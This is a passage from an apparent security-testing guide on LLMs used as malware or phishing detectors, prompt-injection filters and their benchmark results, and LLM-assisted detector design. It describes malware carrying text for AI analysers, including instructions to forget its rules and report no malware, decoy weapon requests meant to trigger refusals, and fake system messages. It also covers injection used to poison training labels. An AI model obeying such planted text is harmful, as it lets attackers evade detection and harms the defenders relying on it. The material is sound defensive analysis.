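Improper output handling also has better fixes than most other entries. Encoding and parameterised queries are decades old, and many web frameworks apply encoding by default, so a lower rank would make sense if developers now use these defences more. The published ranking doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

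The rank is an average over many applications. Tenth place may be too high for an assistant whose answers appear only as plain text. If an assistant's output goes into a browser, a database or a command line, the analyst should test the output handling early, because one missing encoding step can give an attacker the clerk's access.

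## Assessing systems that combine detection and generation

The company's filter and assistant work on the same mailboxes but share no components. Other products combine the two kinds of system more closely. An LLM can act as a detector, a classifier can screen an LLM's inputs and outputs, and developers can use an LLM to build an ordinary detector. Each arrangement gives an attacker a different entry point.

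### An LLM as the detector

A security team might ask an LLM whether a file is malware, or whether a person should review an alert. Software first turns the evidence into text. For a program, the text usually includes the readable strings inside it and code that a tool has reconstructed from the machine instructions. The software adds the analyst's question and sends everything to the LLM, which returns a verdict and often an explanation.

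If the LLM must answer either "malicious" or "harmless", testers can calculate its recall, false-positive rate and precision as they would for the phishing filter. They need to run each sample several times because the answer can vary. If the LLM writes "90% confident", that figure is generated text too, so testers should check its calibration before anyone sets a threshold on it.

In the blog post *GenAI in machine learning*, the computer scientist Lones accepts that LLMs could in principle make better decisions than conventional models, because they can process unstructured data and draw on knowledge beyond what a company has collected. But a conventional model more or less has to use its input, while an LLM can make up data and base its decision on that. Ordinary software can easily catch some of these fabrications, for example by checking that a file contains a suspicious string the LLM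 quotes from it.

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) compared how well a general-purpose LLM and dedicated security tools recognise malicious prompts. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a one-word verdict on each prompt, with instructions placed before and after it to keep the prompt from overriding them. The model caught 93.9% of the attacks but flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught fewer attacks (50.1%) but flagged far fewer harmless prompts (5.7%).

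GPT-3.5 still had the highest accuracy in that test, because 75.8% of the prompts were malicious. On the company's mail, where 0.2% of messages are phishing, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 43,900 of the day's 100,000 messages, and 188 of those flagged would be phishing. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and recognising malicious prompts is a different task from recognising phishing or malware. A company considering an LLM should therefore run it beside the existing detector on the same recent mail and compare their recall and false-positive rates.

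### Malware with messages for AI analysers

An LLM used as a detector reads text that the attacker may have written, which can include instructions to the model. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware prototype called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a string telling any AI model that read it to forget its instructions and report no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the string and continued the analysis. The prototype seemed unfinished in other ways too, since it set up resources it never used.

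Later malware has used similar text in real attacks, with three aims. One is to get the malware classified as harmless, as with Skynet. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces this approach to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The script begins with a comment, addressed to AI models, that it only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at the security group Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers.

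Attackers also try to make the model refuse. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in its script. The comment does nothing when the script runs. The attackers evidently hoped that an AI scanner would decline the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the same trick in June in a campaign that spread through software packages.

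The remaining aim is to stop the analysis by confusing or exhausting the model. According to ESET, one package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code. The repetition could use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, full disks and failed operations. The messages imitate the format of status reports that an AI triage tool might receive about its own session, so the model might act as if the session had broken down.

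SentinelLABS reports no test of whether these messages worked, and ESET describes the nuclear-weapon comment as an attempt. The best measurement comes from Fetterman, who studied 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Even the most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs, but adding a comment takes almost no effort.

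Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text because it has to be readable. They can detect a comment that attackers copy word for word, and a sentence asking AI models to ignore a program is good evidence that the program is malicious. But attackers can reword the comment, and some harmless programs, including AI products and their tests, also contain instructions for AI models, so searching for the text will miss some attacks and raise some false alarms.

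Dropping the LLM wouldn't necessarily protect a company better. When SentinelLABS wrote about the Apple backdoor, no static scanner on VirusTotal detected it, and Apple's rule matched only that exact file's hash.

### What planted text can do to a triage queue

With a threshold of 0.5, the company's filter flags 689 messages a day, and people need 57 hours to review them. Suppose an LLM reviews them first. It correctly closes 400 of the 499 false alarms and wrongly closes five of the 190 phishing emails, which saves about 34 hours and leaves recall at 92.5%. Now suppose that every phishing email contains text that works against the LLM as often as Fetterman's best techniques did. The LLM would release about 66 of the 190, and recall would fall to 62%. Ordinary tests of the LLM would not reveal this drop. Fetterman tested malware analysis, so the rate for email could be quite different.

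The company could let the LLM reorder the queue but not close alerts. Planted text could then delay a review but not prevent it, although people would still have to read all 689 messages. A compromise is to let the LLM close only alerts that the filter scored below, say, 0.6. The LLM then couldn't close an alert that had a high score from the filter, which doesn't follow instructions.

Refusals also need a rule. A refusal lets the attacker's file through only if the surrounding software treats a file with no verdict as clean. If the software holds the file for a person to review, the attacker gains a delay and could try to fill the review queue with files that no model will finish reading.

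Check Point Research also describes analysis tools that let an LLM run commands on a computer. If the LLM follows an instruction planted in malware, the attacker could then run commands on that computer as well as cause a wrong verdict. Such a tool belongs on an isolated machine with no company credentials, like any other program that handles live malware.

### A classifier that screens an LLM

A screening classifier could check the clerk's request to the mail assistant, the documents the assistant retrieves, or the finished draft, and block anything that scores above a threshold. If it checked only the request, it would miss a phisher's instructions, which arrive in an email. Attackers can evade or poison the classifier as they can any detection model, and its false positives interrupt ordinary work. Adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to a defence, have defeated many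 such filters.

Palit and Woods found 13 products that filter an LLM's inputs or outputs but could test only seven, because most of the commercial vendors didn't take part. They wrote or generated 500 prompts aimed at a translation assistant, a finance chatbot, a database tool and a general chatbot, and ran each one first by itself and then with the application's system prompt in front. They also used Deepset, a public collection of malicious and harmless prompts.

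Each cell below gives the share of attacks that the tool missed, then the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Tool | Prompts alone | With system prompt | Public Deepset collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 49.9%; 5.7% | 29.1%; 14.0% | 29.3%; 0.7% |
| LLM Guard | 39.6%; 12.3% | 43.8%; 36.3% | 58.6%; 1.0% |
| Vigil | 48.4%; 9.0% | 58.4%; 4.1% | 54.8%; 1.2% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 63.6%; 6.6% | 52.0%; 7.4% | 61.1%; 0.0% |
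| Rebuff | 16.0%; 68.0% | Timed out | 24.4%; 28.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison | 6.1%; 43.8% | 1.1%; 85.9% | 5.0%; 43.1% |

No tool both missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts on the first two tests. Adding the system prompt made Lakera Guard catch more attacks but flag more harmless prompts, so a vendor's results may not hold once a company connects the filter to its own application. Palit and Woods suspect that some tools did well on Deepset because their developers had trained on it, though Deepset's attacks were also simpler.

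The false-positive rates are rough estimates. The first two tests had only 121 harmless prompts, so Lakera Guard's 5.7% is about seven mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be roughly 3% to 11%. Thirty of the harmless prompts also imitated attacks, which would make the measured rate higher than it would be on office requests. Even so, at 5.7% the filter would wrongly flag about 114 of the assistant's 2,000 daily requests, enough that clerks would soon complain.

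Speed also varied widely in the first test. Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt, Vigil took 2.9 and Rebuff took 29. The assistant adds five excerpts to each request, so screening them one after another with Vigil would add about 15 seconds to every answer. The versions tested are now at least two years old, so the table is more useful as a model for a company's own test than as a buying guide.

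### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a much better filter stops 99% of attack attempts, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.95% of attempts. With a miss rate of 50%, like Lakera Guard's in the first test, five attempts would be enough for a 97% chance.

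As in the injection tests, the attempts may not be independent. Most classifiers always classify the same text the same way, so 100 copies of one message amount to a single attempt. A message that passes the filter can also still fail, because the LLM may ignore the instruction. If the LLM follows 8% of the instructions that get through, whatever their wording, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 8%.

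A filter can replace some manual checking. It can easily stop crude attacks, record who is trying them, and catch a known secret before it leaves the system. But it can't replace access permissions. If the assistant's account has no access to the personnel folder, an attacker can't use the assistant to reach it, however they word the request. A filter also can't replace output encoding or designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what planted text can cause instead of trying to recognise it. The analyst should therefore run the permission tests with the filter switched off, and accept the results only if the company could tolerate the damage that is still possible.

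Attackers can also use the filter against the company. A phisher who writes a forbidden request into an email might get the assistant's filter to block the summary of that email and of the genuine messages in the same batch. Screening each message separately would limit the block to the phisher's email.

### Generative AI in building a detector

Developers may use an LLM to write a detector's code, label its training data or explain its verdicts. The finished detector might contain no LLM, so an analyst who looks only at the running model will miss the LLM as a source of error.

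In *Pitfalls and risks of generative AI in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial in the journal *Patterns*, Lones considers four roles for generative AI: a component of a machine-learning pipeline, the pipeline's designer, a source of synthetic data, and an analyst of results. Lones argues that developers underestimate what they give up in each. According to Cohen's *Generative AI increases risks of cyberattacks and data leaks*, Lones also warns that an LLM's code may contain mistakes or use outdated or invented packages, that generated labels can distort a dataset, and that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be persuasive but unreliable.

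When a system uses generative AI in several roles, those uses can also "interact in unpredictable and hard to understand ways", Lones told Cohen. He advises developers to keep such systems simple, especially where decisions affect people's lives or livelihoods. He also recommends reviewing code and outputs by hand and recording where generative AI contributed. In his blog post, he describes two more problems that would affect the company's tests. A supplier can change a model's behaviour in an update without telling anyone, and an evaluation can be worthless if the LLM saw the test data during training.

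An earlier survey, *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024), gives examples of errors LLMs make in the design role. LLMs recommended outdated models or unsuitable settings, and proposed features that sounded logical but didn't match the data. Some agents changed a pipeline in ways that contradicted the user's task. The survey suggests having several models check one another's suggestions, but this helps only when they don't make the same mistake.

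Labels are the most serious weakness for a phishing filter. Suppose an LLM labels the company's training and test mail, and marks polite requests to change bank details as harmless. Of 200 phishing emails, it mislabels only the 20 from fake suppliers. A filter that learned these labels perfectly would catch all 180 emails labelled as phishing, for an apparent recall of 100%. Its true recall would be 90%, because it would miss the 20 fake-supplier emails, including the phisher's message to the clerk.

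Prompt injection against an LLM that labels training data can poison the model trained on those labels, even if that model is itself immune to prompt injection. For example, a company's logistic-regression email filter can't follow instructions, but an LLM that labels its training emails can. A phisher could add a sentence to an email that persuades the LLM to label it harmless, and the filter would then learn to classify similar emails as harmless.

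Some of Lones's objections apply less to a detector that runs without an LLM. For instance, having an LLM write the training program doesn't make the detector more opaque. The filter would still have three weights and a constant, and anyone could work out why it gave a message a score of 0.85. Developers can test the finished program as often as they like before using it on live mail. They need some labels from people who didn't see the LLM's answers, and those labels should include rare and difficult cases.

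The tutorial also gives advice rather than reporting a new experiment, so it can't show that an LLM makes more mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work, who also write insecure code and mislabel email. The company can compare their email labelling by having the LLM and two experienced reviewers separately label the same 500 phishing and 500 harmless emails, then investigating every disagreement. Lones mentions spam detection as a routine use where mistakes do little harm, but they can do more harm in a filter that has to stop forged invoices.

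An LLM's explanation of a filter's verdict needs its own check. For the message that scored 0.85, the filter added 3 points for the new link domain, 1.5 for the new sender and 1.2 for the payment request. An LLM might attribute the same verdict to the email's urgent tone, which isn't one of the filter's features. A tester can change whatever the explanation mentions and see whether the score moves. It is safer to give the LLM the points for each feature and ask it only to put them into a sentence.

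### Replacing the phishing filter with an LLM

The company now considers replacing its filter with an LLM that reads each message and returns "phishing" or "harmless". In the grid, the filter would move from the predictive row to the generative row but stay in the same column, so almost all the earlier tests still apply. The testers reword phishing emails to look for evasion, measure recall and precision on recent mail at the real base rate, and rehearse the rollback plan. If the company fine-tunes the LLM on its archive, they also repeat the poisoning and membership inference tests.

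The test for instructions needs a control, because adding any text to an email might change the verdict. Suppose the LLM blocks 470 of 500 phishing emails. The testers add a paragraph about the weather to each of the 470, and the LLM delivers 15. They then replace that paragraph with an equally long one addressed to an AI reader, and the LLM delivers 94. The instruction attack succeeded on 20% of the 470 emails, but the extra text alone accounts for about 3 of those 20 percentage points.

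The company needs several other new tests:

| Test | Method | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Submit each of 200 messages ten times | How many messages receive both verdicts |
| Missing verdicts | Send very long messages and ones likely to cause a refusal | Whether the mail server delivers or holds them |
| Cost | Include puzzles that invite long reasoning | Tokens and seconds per message |
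| Supplier updates | Rerun a fixed set of labelled mail every day | Changes in recall and false-positive rate |
| Leaks between messages | Put a unique code in one message, then submit others | Whether the code appears in a later output |

The company should also withdraw some rights before the LLM sees live mail:

- Deleting messages, or removing them after delivery. The LLM returns a label, and ordinary software moves flagged mail to quarantine for 30 days.
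- Opening links or loading images.
- Reading company files, other people's messages or a memory of earlier ones. Each request should contain one message and the few facts about its sender that the LLM needs.
- Editing the blocklist, the record of trusted senders or the labels in the training archive.

Without those rights, an instruction in a phishing email can change little except the verdict on that email, and the phisher could already change that by evasion. The exception is that it can also affect genuine mail that quotes it. If a supplier replies to a fraudulent message with a warning, and the quoted text makes the LLM refuse or answer "phishing", the warning goes into quarantine. Testers should include some replies like this among the harmless mail.

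Cost and confidentiality may decide the matter anyway. At the prices used earlier, reading 100,000 messages averaging 1,500 tokens each costs $300 a day, and generating 500 tokens of reasoning on each adds $500. Unless the company hosts the model itself, the model's supplier also receives all of the company's incoming mail.

The company could keep the old filter and send the LLM only the messages that score between 0.2 and 0.8. That is 1,932 messages a day, at a cost of about $15. The old filter would still block everything above 0.8, whatever instructions those emails contained. The fake supplier's email scores 0.21, just high enough to reach the LLM, but the four phishing emails that score below 0.2 would not be sent to it.
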